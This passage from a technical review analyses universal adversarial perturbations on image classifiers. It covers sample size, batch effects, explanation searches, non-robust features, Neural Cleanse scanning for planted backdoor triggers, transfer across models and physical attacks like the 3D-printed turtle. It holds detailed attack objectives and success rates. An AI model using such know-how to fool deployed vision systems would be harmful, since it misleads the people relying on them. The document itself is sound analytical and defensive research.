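| Places365 | 42.6 | 60.0 | 73.4 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The choice of photographs made little difference. Even the seven-point drop for Places365 on VGG-19 is hard to interpret, because the ratios in that case had a standard deviation of 17 points across target classes. The fourth premise can therefore be relaxed. The sample does not have to come from the distribution under attack, as long as it gives similar ascent directions on average.

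Running the search on plain white images or Gaussian noise instead of photographs gave weaker perturbations. Perhaps the search needs the edges and textures of real photographs to find a pattern that works across them. If so, "noise" is a loose description of the photographs, because their statistics matter.

### How many images the search needs

In the model with one shared direction, the image-specific part of the average shrinks as the sample grows, so the results on the sample and on new images should converge. Measurements by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fit this well. With a sample of 10,000 images, the untargeted fooling ratios on the sample and the validation set differed by at most 2.4 percentage points across six networks and two norm bounds. For CaffeNet under the ℓ∞ bound, the ratio was 93.1% on the sample and 93.3% on the validation set.

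Smaller samples reveal large differences between networks. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, compared samples of 500 and 10,000 ImageNet images, again with untargeted attacks and an ℓ∞ bound of 10. They used the batch method of Shafahi and colleagues and an improved version of their own that combines many gradients before each step. The fooling ratios on unseen images were, in per cent:

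| Network | Batch steps, 500 images | Batch steps, 10,000 images | Combined gradients, 500 images | Combined gradients, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.4 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 97.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 41.7 | 90.7 | 68.3 | 90.6 |
| VGG-16 | 81.7 | 93.5 | 89.8 | 98.0 |
| VGG-19 | 75.7 | 92.9 | 88.7 | 97.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 23.4 | 90.8 | 52.1 | 93.2 |

500 images were nearly enough on AlexNet, but gave a fooling ratio of only 23.4% on ResNet-152 with ordinary batch steps. The shared component may be weaker relative to the private ones on ResNet-152, so averaging has more to cancel. The search method also matters, since combining gradients more than doubled the ratio on ResNet-152 without any new images.

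The model also gives a rough estimate of the sample size needed. If a shared perturbation must be k times as long as a tailored one for the same gain, the gain on new images reaches half the gain on the sample when the sample has k² − 1 images. The earlier length estimates of 50 for a tailored perturbation and 2,000 for a universal one make k about 40, which gives a sample of about 1,600 images. This is probably too high, because 2,000 was an upper bound, but it falls between 500 images, where some networks resist the perturbation, and 10,000, where none do.

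Liu and colleagues found that the fooling ratio on VGG-16 levelled off as the sample of images grew, and Wang and colleagues saw a similar plateau in their pathology tests. The model predicts a plateau because only the shared component remains once the private ones have cancelled. A source-class attack may reach its plateau sooner, since photographs of one class, such as ostriches, vary less than photographs of a thousand classes.

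### Batch size and flat maxima

The third premise requires the search to average over many images, but these can be spread over several batches. In the search of Akhtar and colleagues, the running average m reduces random variation about as much as a plain average over 19 batches would. At 64 source images per batch, that is about 1,200 images, nearly as many as the class contains. The comparison is approximate because the gradients come from slightly different stages of the perturbation.

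Searches that use only the sign of each batch gradient lose more information, because a weak gradient in one batch can cancel a strong one in the next. When Liu and colleagues measured gradients during real searches, successive gradients agreed poorly with small batches and much better with large ones. Fooling ratios rose with batch size at first but fell for very large batches.

They explain this fall by analogy with network training. The noise in small batches may help a search escape from narrow peaks, where success depends on the exact images in the sample, and settle on broad ones that also work on new images. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) calls the corresponding, long-standing idea for network weights the flat minima hypothesis. It mentions empirical work that links sharp minima to worse generalisation after training with large batches.

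Their method tries to combine the advantages of both. For each batch of 250 images, it takes a series of trial steps on smaller batches (ten images for VGG-16) and adds up the gradients. It then returns to the starting perturbation and takes one real step along the sign of the sum. As a control, they kept the perturbation from the trial steps instead of using the summed gradients. This computed the same number of gradients but gave clearly worse results, so extra computation alone does not explain the improvement.

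The control supports the point about signs better than the point about flat peaks, because summing before taking the sign would help even if every peak were equally broad. The decline at very large batch sizes is better evidence for flatness, but it could have other causes. For instance, a search with larger batches takes fewer steps per pass through the sample and may not have finished.

The analogy also has a gap. Adding p to a new image x′ is the same as adding p + (x′ − x) to an old image x. The difference between two photographs probably has a length in the tens of thousands, while the perturbation's length is 2,000 or 4,500. A flat peak in a small neighbourhood of p therefore does not guarantee that p will work on new images. Flatness may help to choose between perturbations, but the images must already share some structure for any perturbation to generalise.

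Recent work on flatness often has a different goal. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) also compares optimising a perturbation with training a model, but it treats another model, rather than another image, as the test data. A perturbation could work on new images but fail on a new model, or the reverse.

### Fitting many images without a shared direction

A perturbation may work on every image in its sample without relying on a direction the images share. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, searched for a single perturbation that gives each image in a set its own randomly chosen label, so that the first might have to be classified as a tree, the second as a plane and the third as a dinosaur. The images came from CIFAR10, enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, and the model was a ResNet-50 with the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The search minimised the average cross-entropy with the Adam optimiser, much as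 a universal attack would.

After 200 steps, the search succeeded on every image in sets of up to about 160. In larger sets it succeeded on more images in total, but not on all of them. A single shared direction could not produce this result, because the images had to move towards different labels. The search found a perturbation with a separate effect on each image, like the one for nine images in the model without a shared component.

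Fort explains the result in terms of how many regions around each image the network confidently assigns to some class. If these regions lie in unrelated places around different images, a random perturbation has a 1/C chance of giving one image its assigned label, where C is the number of classes. For n images the chance is (1/C)ⁿ, so the search needs about Cⁿ regions to choose from. Success on 100 images with 1,000 classes would require about 10³⁰⁰ regions around each image.

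For a universal perturbation to work, the regions for its target class must lie in similar places around different images. If the regions around different images were unrelated, sending 10,000 images to a single label would be as hard as sending them to 10,000 assigned labels, and would require about 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰ regions. Yet targeted universal perturbations succeed on most of a far larger population of images.

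Two results suggest that a close fit depends little on meaningful image content. Random noise images were about as easy to attack as real ones, and a network trained on random labels was easier to attack than one trained on the correct labels. The perturbations were large compared with a usual ℓ∞ bound of 8 grey levels, so the figure of 160 may not apply to the bounds used in universal attacks.

A similar experiment could serve as a control for the search of Akhtar and colleagues. It would assign every ostrich photograph in the sample a different random target and run the search under the same norm bound. The success rate would estimate how much of the fit comes from separate effects on individual photographs. The fooling ratio on the 50 unseen photographs remains the relevant measure of generalisation.

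Multi-attacks are also a reason to doubt the fifth premise. For one image of an airplane, Fort found a perturbation P such that adding P, 2P, 3P, 4P and 5P produces five different labels. Moving further in the same direction can therefore take an image into a class and then out of it. The linear approximation gives a universal search a good first step, but checking whether the gain holds at full size requires recomputing gradients and testing perturbed images.

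### Observations that could separate the explanations

In a linear classifier, the shared-direction and images-as-noise explanations are equivalent, because the vector w_t is part of every image's ascent direction and also raises the target's logit when it is the only input. The explanations can differ in deep networks, where a perturbation could carry most images across a curved boundary without resembling the target class by itself. The logits of the perturbation alone are therefore a useful test. The "sea lion" result favours the images-as-noise explanation for targeted perturbations. Zhang and colleagues found weaker dominance for an untargeted perturbation, so boundary geometry may play a larger role there.

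The variety of universal perturbations is evidence against a single shared axis. With a large sample, the simple model would give almost the same perturbation every time. But when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled their images, they got perturbations nearly at right angles to one another. A space of many shared curved directions fits this better, and random draws from the curved space on CIFAR10 were just as varied. However, these attacks were all untargeted, so different runs could have favoured different wrong labels. Repeating a targeted search on separate samples with the same target would be a fairer test.

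If the first premise held at full size and each image's tailored perturbation followed that image's ascent direction towards one target, the sum of these perturbations would point roughly along the best shared direction. In the test on CaffeNet, the sum did far worse than the universal perturbation. Curvature could explain this, because tailored perturbations contain no information about the gradients further out. The lack of a target could also explain it, since perturbations towards different labels may cancel. Repeating the test with one target class would rule out this second explanation.

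Selective attacks show that the images cannot be mere noise. Benz and colleagues and, on faces, Akhtar and colleagues found perturbations that fooled the network on most images from the source class and few others. If the source images had no influence on the output, a perturbation that worked on one class would work equally well on all the others. Without a penalty for affecting other classes, though, the perturbations of Benz and colleagues also sent most images from other ImageNet classes to the target. The easiest direction to find seems to be one that nearly all photographs share, and the search has to give up some of it to single out a class.

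## Using the search to inspect a model

Akhtar and colleagues also use their attack to inspect models. They argue that a perturbation for a single image depends on the peculiarities of that image, while one that works on many different images must depend mainly on the model. If such a perturbation has a target class, they argue, it should contain the features the model associates with that class.

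Untargeted universal perturbations also work on many images, but their regular patterns look nothing like objects. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to the untargeted search sending images to random labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues most images ended up with one of a few dominant labels.

### Searching without a norm bound

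Someone inspecting a model doesn't need to hide the perturbation, so Akhtar and colleagues use an unbounded variant of the search that leaves out the projection and lets the pattern grow. They ran it on VGG-16 until the model gave the target label to every validation image of the source class. The resulting patterns repeat visual features of the target class across the image.

Running the search again for the same pair of classes gave a different pattern with the same characteristic features. These features were more pronounced when the source and target classes looked less alike. This may be because the perturbation only has to add what the source images lack. If so, the pattern doesn't show everything the model associates with the target. In the supplement to their 2019 preprint, Akhtar and colleagues say that they chose VGG-16 for its clear patterns and that regularities are harder to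 see in more complex models.

The search kept running until it reached a 100% success rate on the validation images, so that rate isn't an independent result. Even if it were, 50 successes out of 50 would be compatible with a true fooling ratio as low as 94%.

### How far each class has to move

Akhtar and colleagues also used the unbounded search to measure distances between classes on MobileNet-V2. They took five vehicle classes with 965 training images each and searched for perturbations that gave 95% of one class's images the label of another. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of these perturbations over three runs, with the source class on the left and the target class at the top:

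| Source | Space shuttle | Steam locomotive | Airship | School bus | Lifeboat | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | – | 4,364 | 4,118 | 4,679 | 5,039 | 4,550 |
| Steam locomotive | 5,407 | – | 4,955 | 5,845 | 5,680 | 5,472 |
| Airship | 3,586 | 3,993 | – | 3,930 | 3,938 | 3,862 |
| School bus | 7,449 | 6,323 | 6,587 | – | 5,977 | 6,584 |
| Lifeboat | 5,290 | 5,173 | 5,122 | 5,691 | – | 5,319 |

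The lengths are consistent with the results of the bounded attack. With an ℓ2 bound of 4,500, that attack reached fooling ratios of 94% for airship to school bus and 92% for space shuttle to steam locomotive on the same network. Without the bound, the perturbations for these two pairs both have lengths a little below 4,500.

Turning school buses into space shuttles takes a much longer perturbation (7,449) than the reverse (4,679). Akhtar and colleagues suggest that this reflects the shapes of the regions in which the model outputs each label. They think the airship region is like a blob, so its images can move together easily, while the school bus region is relatively flat and spread out.

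The lengths can differ, however, even when the two classes' regions have the same shape. Suppose that images are points on a line, with airships at −1, −2 and −3, school buses at 2, 6 and 10, and the decision boundary at 0. A shift of just over 3 moves every airship into the school bus region, but moving every school bus into the airship region takes a shift of just over 10. Both regions are half-lines, so the lengths differ only because of how far the images lie from the boundary. In a real network, that distance could depend on how confidently the model classifies them.

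In the table, the length depends much more on the source class than on the target. If we fit one number for each source and one for each target, which also allows for the missing entries on the diagonal, the source classes differ by up to about 2,860 and the target classes by only about 560. School bus is the hardest of the five targets in this fit, by a small margin. If its region were unusually spread out, we would expect it to be an easy target.

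The lengths are also only upper limits on how far the images have to move. The unbounded search doesn't penalize length and its steps never shrink, so a shorter perturbation might work just as well. If half of each batch came from other classes, as in the standard search, part of the length may come from keeping those images correctly classified.

During the search, Akhtar and colleagues recorded the most common wrong label at each iteration. When the source and target were both vehicles, the intermediate labels were mostly other vehicles, except when the target was school bus, where the labels were more varied. They take this as evidence that the model's regions for similar classes lie close together. This is plausible, but the perturbation may simply weaken the original label until the runner-up takes over, and the runner-up for a photograph of a vehicle is probably another vehicle. All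 the sources and targets were vehicles, so the experiment doesn't show which labels appear between unrelated classes such as jellyfish and zebra.

### A search designed for explanation

The explanation variant, which Jalwana and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses photographs from all classes except the target and pushes them all towards the target label. The search stops when the average target probability reaches 0.8. The same photograph, called the seed, is in every batch, and changing it changes the final pattern. The 2021 article uses a seed and 255 other validation images.

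The seed has a large influence. Jalwana and colleagues combine the gradients as

g = ½ (seed gradient) + ½ ξ (mean gradient of the other images)

where ξ is the length of the seed's gradient divided by the average length of the others. With their batch size of 32, the seed has a weight of one half and each of the 31 other images has a weight of ξ/62. The other gradients also partly cancel when averaged, so the seed may supply most of the direction. This weakens the argument that the pattern must come from the model because it works on many images. Jalwana and colleagues see the variety across seeds as a sign that the model has learned the general meaning of a class. It also shows that the pattern depends on more than the model and the target.

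At each update, the search tries both adding and subtracting the step, and keeps whichever gives the higher average target probability on the batch. This protects against noisy gradients that would move the pattern the wrong way, and adds variety.

Jalwana and colleagues then project the pattern into an ℓ2 bound of 10, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the bound is 2,550, or about 6.6 grey levels per value if spread evenly. The 2021 article also gives a bound of 10 but does not name the norm. The bound isn't meant to hide the pattern. In the printed algorithm, the first update has a length of 388, which the projection shrinks to 10. Later updates can also be much longer than 10, so older parts of the pattern fade much faster than under the looser ℓ2 bound of the standard attack.

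A separate refinement step concentrates the pattern in certain areas:

1. Feed the perturbation itself, without a photograph, through the model's convolutional layers.
2. Average the resulting maps into one coarse map of how active the layers are in each area.
3. Choose a cut-off with Otsu's method, which finds the value that best separates a low group from a high group.
4. Multiply the perturbation by 5 where the activity is above the cut-off and by 0 elsewhere, after enlarging the map to the size of the image.

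The search then continues from the refined pattern and repeats the refinement every 50 iterations, up to 300 iterations. The final patterns for VGG-16 are compact shapes that people can associate with the target class, although the search used no photographs of that class. Jalwana and colleagues also show recognisable patterns for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2.

The resemblance probably doesn't come from the refinement deleting everything else, because the unbounded variant gives recognisable patterns without refinement, and Jalwana and colleagues show the features of a nail appearing on VGG-16 before the first refinement. But the refinement affects how neat and compact the patterns look. It keeps areas with high average activity, which may not be the areas that matter most for the target label.

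The images used in the search also affect where features appear. Jalwana and colleagues covered the same 64 by 64 area of every photograph with a uniform patch and found that the features of a centipede formed on or near it. The images are identical within the patch, so their gradients there are similar and don't cancel out when averaged. A pattern's position may therefore depend on the photographs as much as on the model.

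The choice of settings is another reason for caution. Jalwana and colleagues chose a probability threshold of 0.8, and mostly show patterns from VGG-16, because the patterns look clearer that way. They also print each pattern next to its label, which makes the resemblance easier to see. A stronger test would be to ask people who don't know the target to pick it from a list. Jalwana and colleagues did run the patterns through other networks, which often gave the intended label with high confidence.

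### Generating and repairing images

The explanation search can also produce more realistic pictures if the model is robust, meaning it was trained with adversarial perturbations. In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues used projected gradient descent on a robust ResNet-50 to generate images and fill in missing parts of photographs. Akhtar and colleagues repeated these tasks on the same classifier with their own search. They drew the seed and the other starting images from a Gaussian distribution fitted to blurry versions of photographs of the target class, so this search did use information about the target's appearance.

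Across 1,000 generated images, the classifier's average confidence in the intended class was 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the earlier method. This mostly shows that the new search is better at raising the classifier's confidence, which is what it optimises. This confidence score isn't an independent measure of image quality.

The inpainting results are better evidence because the original photographs are available for comparison. The seed is the damaged photograph, and the loss penalises changes outside the damaged area. On 1,000 photographs, the average peak signal-to-noise ratio rose from 20.1 to 22.3 decibels, or about 40% less squared error. Structural similarity rose from 0.79 to 0.87. A third measure, which compares images using a neural network's features, hardly changed (0.188 against 0.191, where lower is better).

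Akhtar and colleagues credit the improvement to their perturbations being explanatory, but the two searches differ in other ways, such as using 256 images instead of one. They also accept that ordinary networks would need a more sophisticated external mechanism for such tasks, because robust networks encode the overall structure and texture of an image more clearly. This limitation matters because their main claim is about ordinary networks.

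### Do ordinary networks rely on features people cannot see?

Jalwana and colleagues wanted to weaken a popular view of adversarial perturbations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these perturbations work because networks rely on real patterns in the data that people don't notice. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

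E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is useful but non-robust if this changes once an attacker can choose an allowed perturbation δ for each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] < 0

A toy case shows why a network would use such a feature. Suppose that images have two pixels, with class averages of (2, 0.2) and (−2, −0.2). The first pixel varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 and the second with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Most of the visible difference is in the first pixel, but the second is more reliable, since its average is two standard deviations from zero instead of one. If the pixels vary independently, the best classifier uses the sign of

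0.5 x₁ + 20 x₂

An average image of the first class scores 5. Lowering its second pixel by 0.4 reduces the score to −3 and changes the label, while the same change to the first pixel lowers the score by only 0.2.

The toy case also shows a gap in the argument for using universal perturbations. The classifier's gradient is (0.5, 20) for every image, so averaging over a million images would leave it unchanged. The resulting perturbation describes the model perfectly, yet it is at an angle of 83° to the difference between the class averages. A perturbation can therefore reflect only the model without resembling the target class. Only experiments can show whether it resembles the class in a real network.

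Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks can learn from features of this kind. They gave each training image a new label, used a standard model to compute a small perturbation towards that label, and saved the perturbed image with its new label. To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. They then trained new networks on it and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels:

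| Training set | CIFAR10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones. Random guessing on CIFAR10 would give 10% accuracy, so the networks learned a lot from the perturbations. A small perturbation can also slightly strengthen visible features of the new class, which might explain some of the accuracy in the second row. This doesn't explain the last row well, because all images of one true class there have the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible features would misclassify the test images.

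Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an explanation of an ordinary network can't be both faithful and meaningful to people, because the network uses some features that mean nothing to them. Methods that make explanations look cleaner would then hide part of what the network does. This directly challenges the refinement step, although that step uses only the model's own activity and no outside assumptions about what images look like.

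In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared the representations (the activations in the last layer before the logits) of ordinary and robust networks. On an ordinary ResNet-50, they could change one photograph slightly so that its representation nearly matched that of a very different photograph. On a robust network, this took a much larger change, which made the first photograph look like the second. They also searched for images that strongly activated a single entry of the representation. On the ordinary network, the search produced mostly meaningless patterns. On the robust network, it produced recognisable features, which were the same whichever image the search started from.

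Akhtar and colleagues reply that perturbations for single images are a poor guide to a model's general character. This is a fair objection to judging a network by how those perturbations look. It applies less to the matched representations, because a model that barely distinguishes two completely different pictures has that weakness however it was found. Ilyas and colleagues also don't claim that ordinary networks use only invisible features. A recognisable pattern for "nail" is evidence that some of the network's features make sense to people, but others may not.

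Other work suggests that the two kinds of feature may overlap. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. This would explain how a perturbation can be too faint to notice but recognisable when magnified. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, because researchers had extracted them from networks trained on labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs* allows for perturbations that don't use such features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular set of weights.

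A recognisable pattern doesn't show that a network is hard to attack either. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that the gradients of robust networks follow visible features such as edges, and that large perturbations can make images look like the target class. But *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which training against a weak attack gave similar gradients with little or no robustness.

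### What a recognisable pattern is evidence of

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) provide the best independent test of these claims in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They computed targeted universal perturbations for a ResNet-18 that sorts ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes, using ordinary projected gradient descent on batches, with no seed and no refinement. The magnified patterns still contained shapes like dog and cat heads, birds, and the outlines of cars, so the resemblance is unlikely to come from the extra steps in the explanation variant.

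They then tested whether the recognisable parts of the perturbations produce the target label. They cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels from each perturbation and measured how often each patch alone produced that label. The most effective patches also looked most like the target class, even with all patches scaled to the same ℓ2 length. The universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, while the success rate of image-specific ones fell to the 10% expected by chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

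A third experiment favours Ilyas and colleagues. Park and colleagues repeated the training test with mislabelled images, once with image-specific perturbations and once with universal ones. New networks reached 74.5% accuracy on normal test images with the first and only 23.2% with the second. They also varied the number of images that share a perturbation:

| Images sharing one perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
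|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Making a perturbation work on more images therefore seems to remove much of what a new network could learn from it. Restricting the images to a single source class hardly helped (23.9% accuracy), and restricting them to a single subclass brought the accuracy to 27.1%. Some of the drop may come from a lack of variety, because a network can memorise a pattern that recurs on many training images instead of learning the features it contains.

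If the drop is mostly real, a universal perturbation shows only some of the features the model uses. It contains features that work on almost any image, which happen to be easier for people to recognise, but leaves out many that image-specific attacks exploit and that help classify real photographs. In that case, Akhtar and colleagues are right that ordinary networks respond to recognisable features, but their patterns are poor evidence that only these features matter.

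The search can show that a pattern is enough to produce a label, but not that the model uses that pattern on real photographs. To test whether it does, one could remove the pattern's features from real photographs of zebras and check whether the model stops labelling them "zebra". Removing other features of similar size would serve as a control.

### Searching for planted triggers

Someone who controls part of a model's training data can plant a backdoor. The model then works normally on most images, but when an image contains a trigger, such as a small sticker, it outputs a label the attacker chose. The trigger acts like a targeted universal perturbation deliberately built into the weights, so an inspector can look for it with a similar search.

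Neural Cleanse, a scanning method from 2019, does this for every label in turn. It searches for a mask m, which sets the opacity at each pixel, and a pattern Δ that minimise

E[ J( (1 − m) · x + m · Δ, t ) ] + λ Σ m

over clean images x, where J is the cross-entropy for the label t under test. The second term keeps the mask small. If t has a backdoor, a small patch should be enough, while other labels should need a much larger one. Neural Cleanse looks for labels whose masks are unusually small compared with the median.

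Suppose five labels need masks of size 95, 100, 105, 110 and 20. The median is 100, and the median absolute deviation from it is 5. Multiplying this deviation by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives about 7.4. The last label's mask size is nearly 11 of these units below the median, far beyond the usual cut-off of 2.

The distances on MobileNet-V2, which has no known backdoor, offer some indirect support for this comparison. They varied little between target classes, so an unusually easy target would stand out. But they varied a lot between source classes, so a scan should use the same mix of images for every label.

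A large trigger is hard to find with this method because it doesn't leave an unusually small mask. A trigger that works on only one source class is also hard to find, because no small patch sends images of all classes to the target. Searching every pair of source and target classes would solve this, but a model with 1,000 classes then needs 999,000 searches instead of 1,000. A clean model may also have a class that is naturally easy to reach, which would cause a false alarm.

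Feature-level attacks make the result of a search easier to interpret. Casper and colleagues change the internal values of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly, so the perturbation tends to look like an object or a texture. They check their interpretation by pasting a natural picture of that object into photographs and seeing whether the model's label changes. If it does, the effect can't depend on faint details of the original perturbation that people overlooked.

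Casper and colleagues later planted triggers in an ImageNet network and tested whether visualisations helped people identify them. Because the researchers knew the correct answers, they could count how often a tool succeeded instead of judging whether its pictures looked convincing. The same test would suit Akhtar and colleagues' explanation search, since it would show whether people can use the patterns to learn something new about a model.

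## Other models, cameras and vision-language models

A fooling ratio on unseen photographs measures how well a perturbation generalises to new images on the model the attacker used in the search. A perturbation transfers if it also works when something else changes, such as the model or the way a camera records the picture. The same perturbation might make VGG-16 classify nearly every ostrich as a zebra, but ResNet-50 almost none.

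The search of Akhtar and colleagues averages only over images, so its objective does not measure success on a second model or on a photograph of a printout. If a perturbation still transfers, the new model must respond to it in much the same way as the old one, or the perturbation must survive the new viewing conditions.

### Why a second model might respond to the same pattern

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, argue that two networks trained well on the same data learn similar internal representations, even though their weights differ. They expect more similarity when the architectures are alike. They state the first claim as a lemma but don't define how to measure similarity, so it is closer to a hypothesis. It suggests that attacks should transfer less well between models trained on different data or different sets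 of classes.

The argument about a component that different images share also works for models. Suppose that model f has the ascent direction s + 2r_f after averaging over all images. All models share s, while r_f belongs to model f alone, and all of these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If an attacker averages over M models and takes a perturbation of length 1 along the result, it gains √(1 + 4/M) on each of those models and 1/√(1 + 4/M) on a new one:

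| Models in the search | Gain on those models | Gain on a new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 1.03 | 0.97 |

More photographs don't help with this problem, because r_f is part of the average direction in a search on one model, and averaging over a million images preserves it just as it preserves s. r_f cancels only when the attacker averages over models, which weakens the attack on each model in the search.

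### Transfer between image classifiers

Untargeted universal perturbations transfer fairly well. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one for VGG-19 that changed 77.8% of labels on that network and more than 53% on each of five others. Hayes and Danezis trained a generator against VGG-19 on CIFAR10. Its perturbations produced an error rate of 61.2% on ResNet-101, 5.4 points lower than on VGG-19.

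Targeted transfer is harder, and *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that few papers on universal perturbations discuss it. Akhtar and colleagues report their main fooling ratios only for the network used to compute each perturbation.

An untargeted attack can transfer to a second network where a targeted one fails. Suppose a perturbation weakens the evidence for "ostrich" on two networks, and the next most likely label is "zebra" on the first but "crane" on the second. An untargeted attack succeeds on both, but an attack with "zebra" as its target succeeds only on the first. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that many attacks rely on the position of class boundaries, which differs from model to model. They instead trained a generator to make the perturbed images resemble the target class as a whole.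 When trained against VGG-19 and tested on a WideResNet, it achieved a targeted success rate of 32.63% on ImageNet, although it made a separate perturbation for each image.

The best recent figures for a single shared perturbation come from *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*. Its search uses only CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, and public images that don't overlap with the classes under attack. The paper compares it with CleanSheet, an earlier universal method that averages over several small convolutional networks trained on the target dataset. With "hen" as the target class, the ImageNet success rates were:

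| Model under attack | CleanSheet | Search on CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 63.0% | 77.2% |
| VGG | 66.8% | 65.8% |
| MobileNet | 65.2% | 85.1% |
| ShuffleNet | 52.4% | 75.4% |
| DenseNet | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ViT | 24.7% | 63.4% |
| Swin | 27.6% | 40.8% |
| Average | 52.9% | 69.7% |

CleanSheet did much worse on the two transformers, ViT and Swin, than on the convolutional networks. Its own models were all convolutional, so this fits the idea that perturbations transfer better between similar architectures. But architecture can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP's image encoder in these tests was a ViT, and its perturbation still worked better on most convolutional networks than on ViT.

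These rates are high for targeted transfer, but the default ℓ∞ bound was 32, about twice the bound Akhtar and colleagues used. On CIFAR10, lowering the bound from 32 to 16 reduced the success rate from 96.3% to 71.1%. The ImageNet results also cover only one target class, "hen". It was among the model's five most likely labels for 95.5% of images on average, so many of the failures were near misses. ImageNet has several similar birds, such as "cock" and "partridge", that the model can rank above it.

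Universality may itself help targeted transfer. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports that perturbations which work on more images tend to transfer better to other models. Its method uses a single image and looks for a perturbation that works across different regions of it, so that the perturbation's features dominate the image's. In the tests of *One Surrogate*, this method averaged 39.7% when the attacker computed perturbations on a ResNet-50, compared with 28.2% for an earlier image-specific method. But it reached only 7.6% on ViT, a very different network from ResNet-50, and did worse than the earlier method on ShuffleNet.

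### What averaging over several models adds

To include models in the search, the attacker adds a second average:

max over p of E over x, f of log P_f(t | x + p)

Here P_f is the probability that model f assigns. Each step then adds up gradients from several networks, or draws one network at random.

Jalwana and colleagues tested this with untargeted perturbations. To avoid shared training data, which they consider a flaw in most earlier transfer experiments, they collected about two million images from online services and trained their own substitute models. They then trained generators to fool those models and tested the resulting perturbations on standard ImageNet networks. When each substitute recognised only two classes, the perturbations lowered accuracy by 20.5 points using one substitute, 23.0 using two and 33.6 using three.

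The number of classes mattered at least as much. With the same three architectures, the drop rose to 40.3 points for 14 classes and 53.9 for about 25. Jalwana and colleagues suggest that a model with few classes to tell apart can rely on uninteresting features, so a perturbation that disrupts those features does less damage to a network that has learned a thousand classes.

They also repeated the test with ImageNet networks on both sides, so that the substitutes and the models under attack shared their training data and all 1,000 labels:

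| Substitute models | Accuracy drop, separate data | Accuracy drop, shared data and labels |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 53.9 points | 57.8 points |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 57.1 points | 67.5 points |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 58.1 points | 71.9 points |

Sharing data and labels was therefore associated with an extra drop of 4 to 14 points. Only part of this drop comes from the data, because the substitutes in the last column also had about forty times as many classes.

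Using more models didn't always help. When the researchers used ImageNet networks as substitutes to attack their own two-class models, two substitutes lowered accuracy slightly less than one did (29.3 points against 30.1). The choice of architectures changed along with their number, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of averaging. Lost accuracy is also a poor guide to how often a perturbation would produce a chosen label.

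### Rotation, scale and lighting in the same average

A camera rarely sees a picture exactly as the attacker computed it. The picture may be tilted, closer or further away, or under a yellow lamp. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues put these changes into the objective. Their method, expectation over transformation, draws a random transformation τ at each step and looks for an image x′ that maximises

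E over τ of log P(t | τ(x′))

while limiting the average visible difference between τ(x′) and τ(x), where x is the original. The attacker chooses the distribution of τ, which can include rotations, changes of scale, lighting and camera noise. The gradient passes back through each transformation. A rotation, for example, computes every new pixel as a weighted sum of old pixels, so backpropagation can send the gradient back along the same weights.

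For example, a perturbation of stripes one pixel wide, alternating between +1 and −1, might exactly match the weights of a linear classifier. If the camera shifts the picture by one pixel, every stripe lands on a weight of the opposite sign, and the perturbation lowers the target class's score instead of raising it. If no shift and a one-pixel shift are equally likely, the average effect is zero. Stripes eight pixels wide, matched to weights of the same width, keep 75% of their effect after the shift and 87.5% on average. A search over random shifts therefore favors coarser patterns, even if finer ones work better on an unshifted image.

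Athalye and colleagues also applied the method to solid objects by simulating views of a textured 3D model from many angles. They printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle by Inception-V3 and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs and "turtle" in only two. They also printed a baseball with "espresso" as the target class, and the classifier gave it that label in 59 of 100 photographs.

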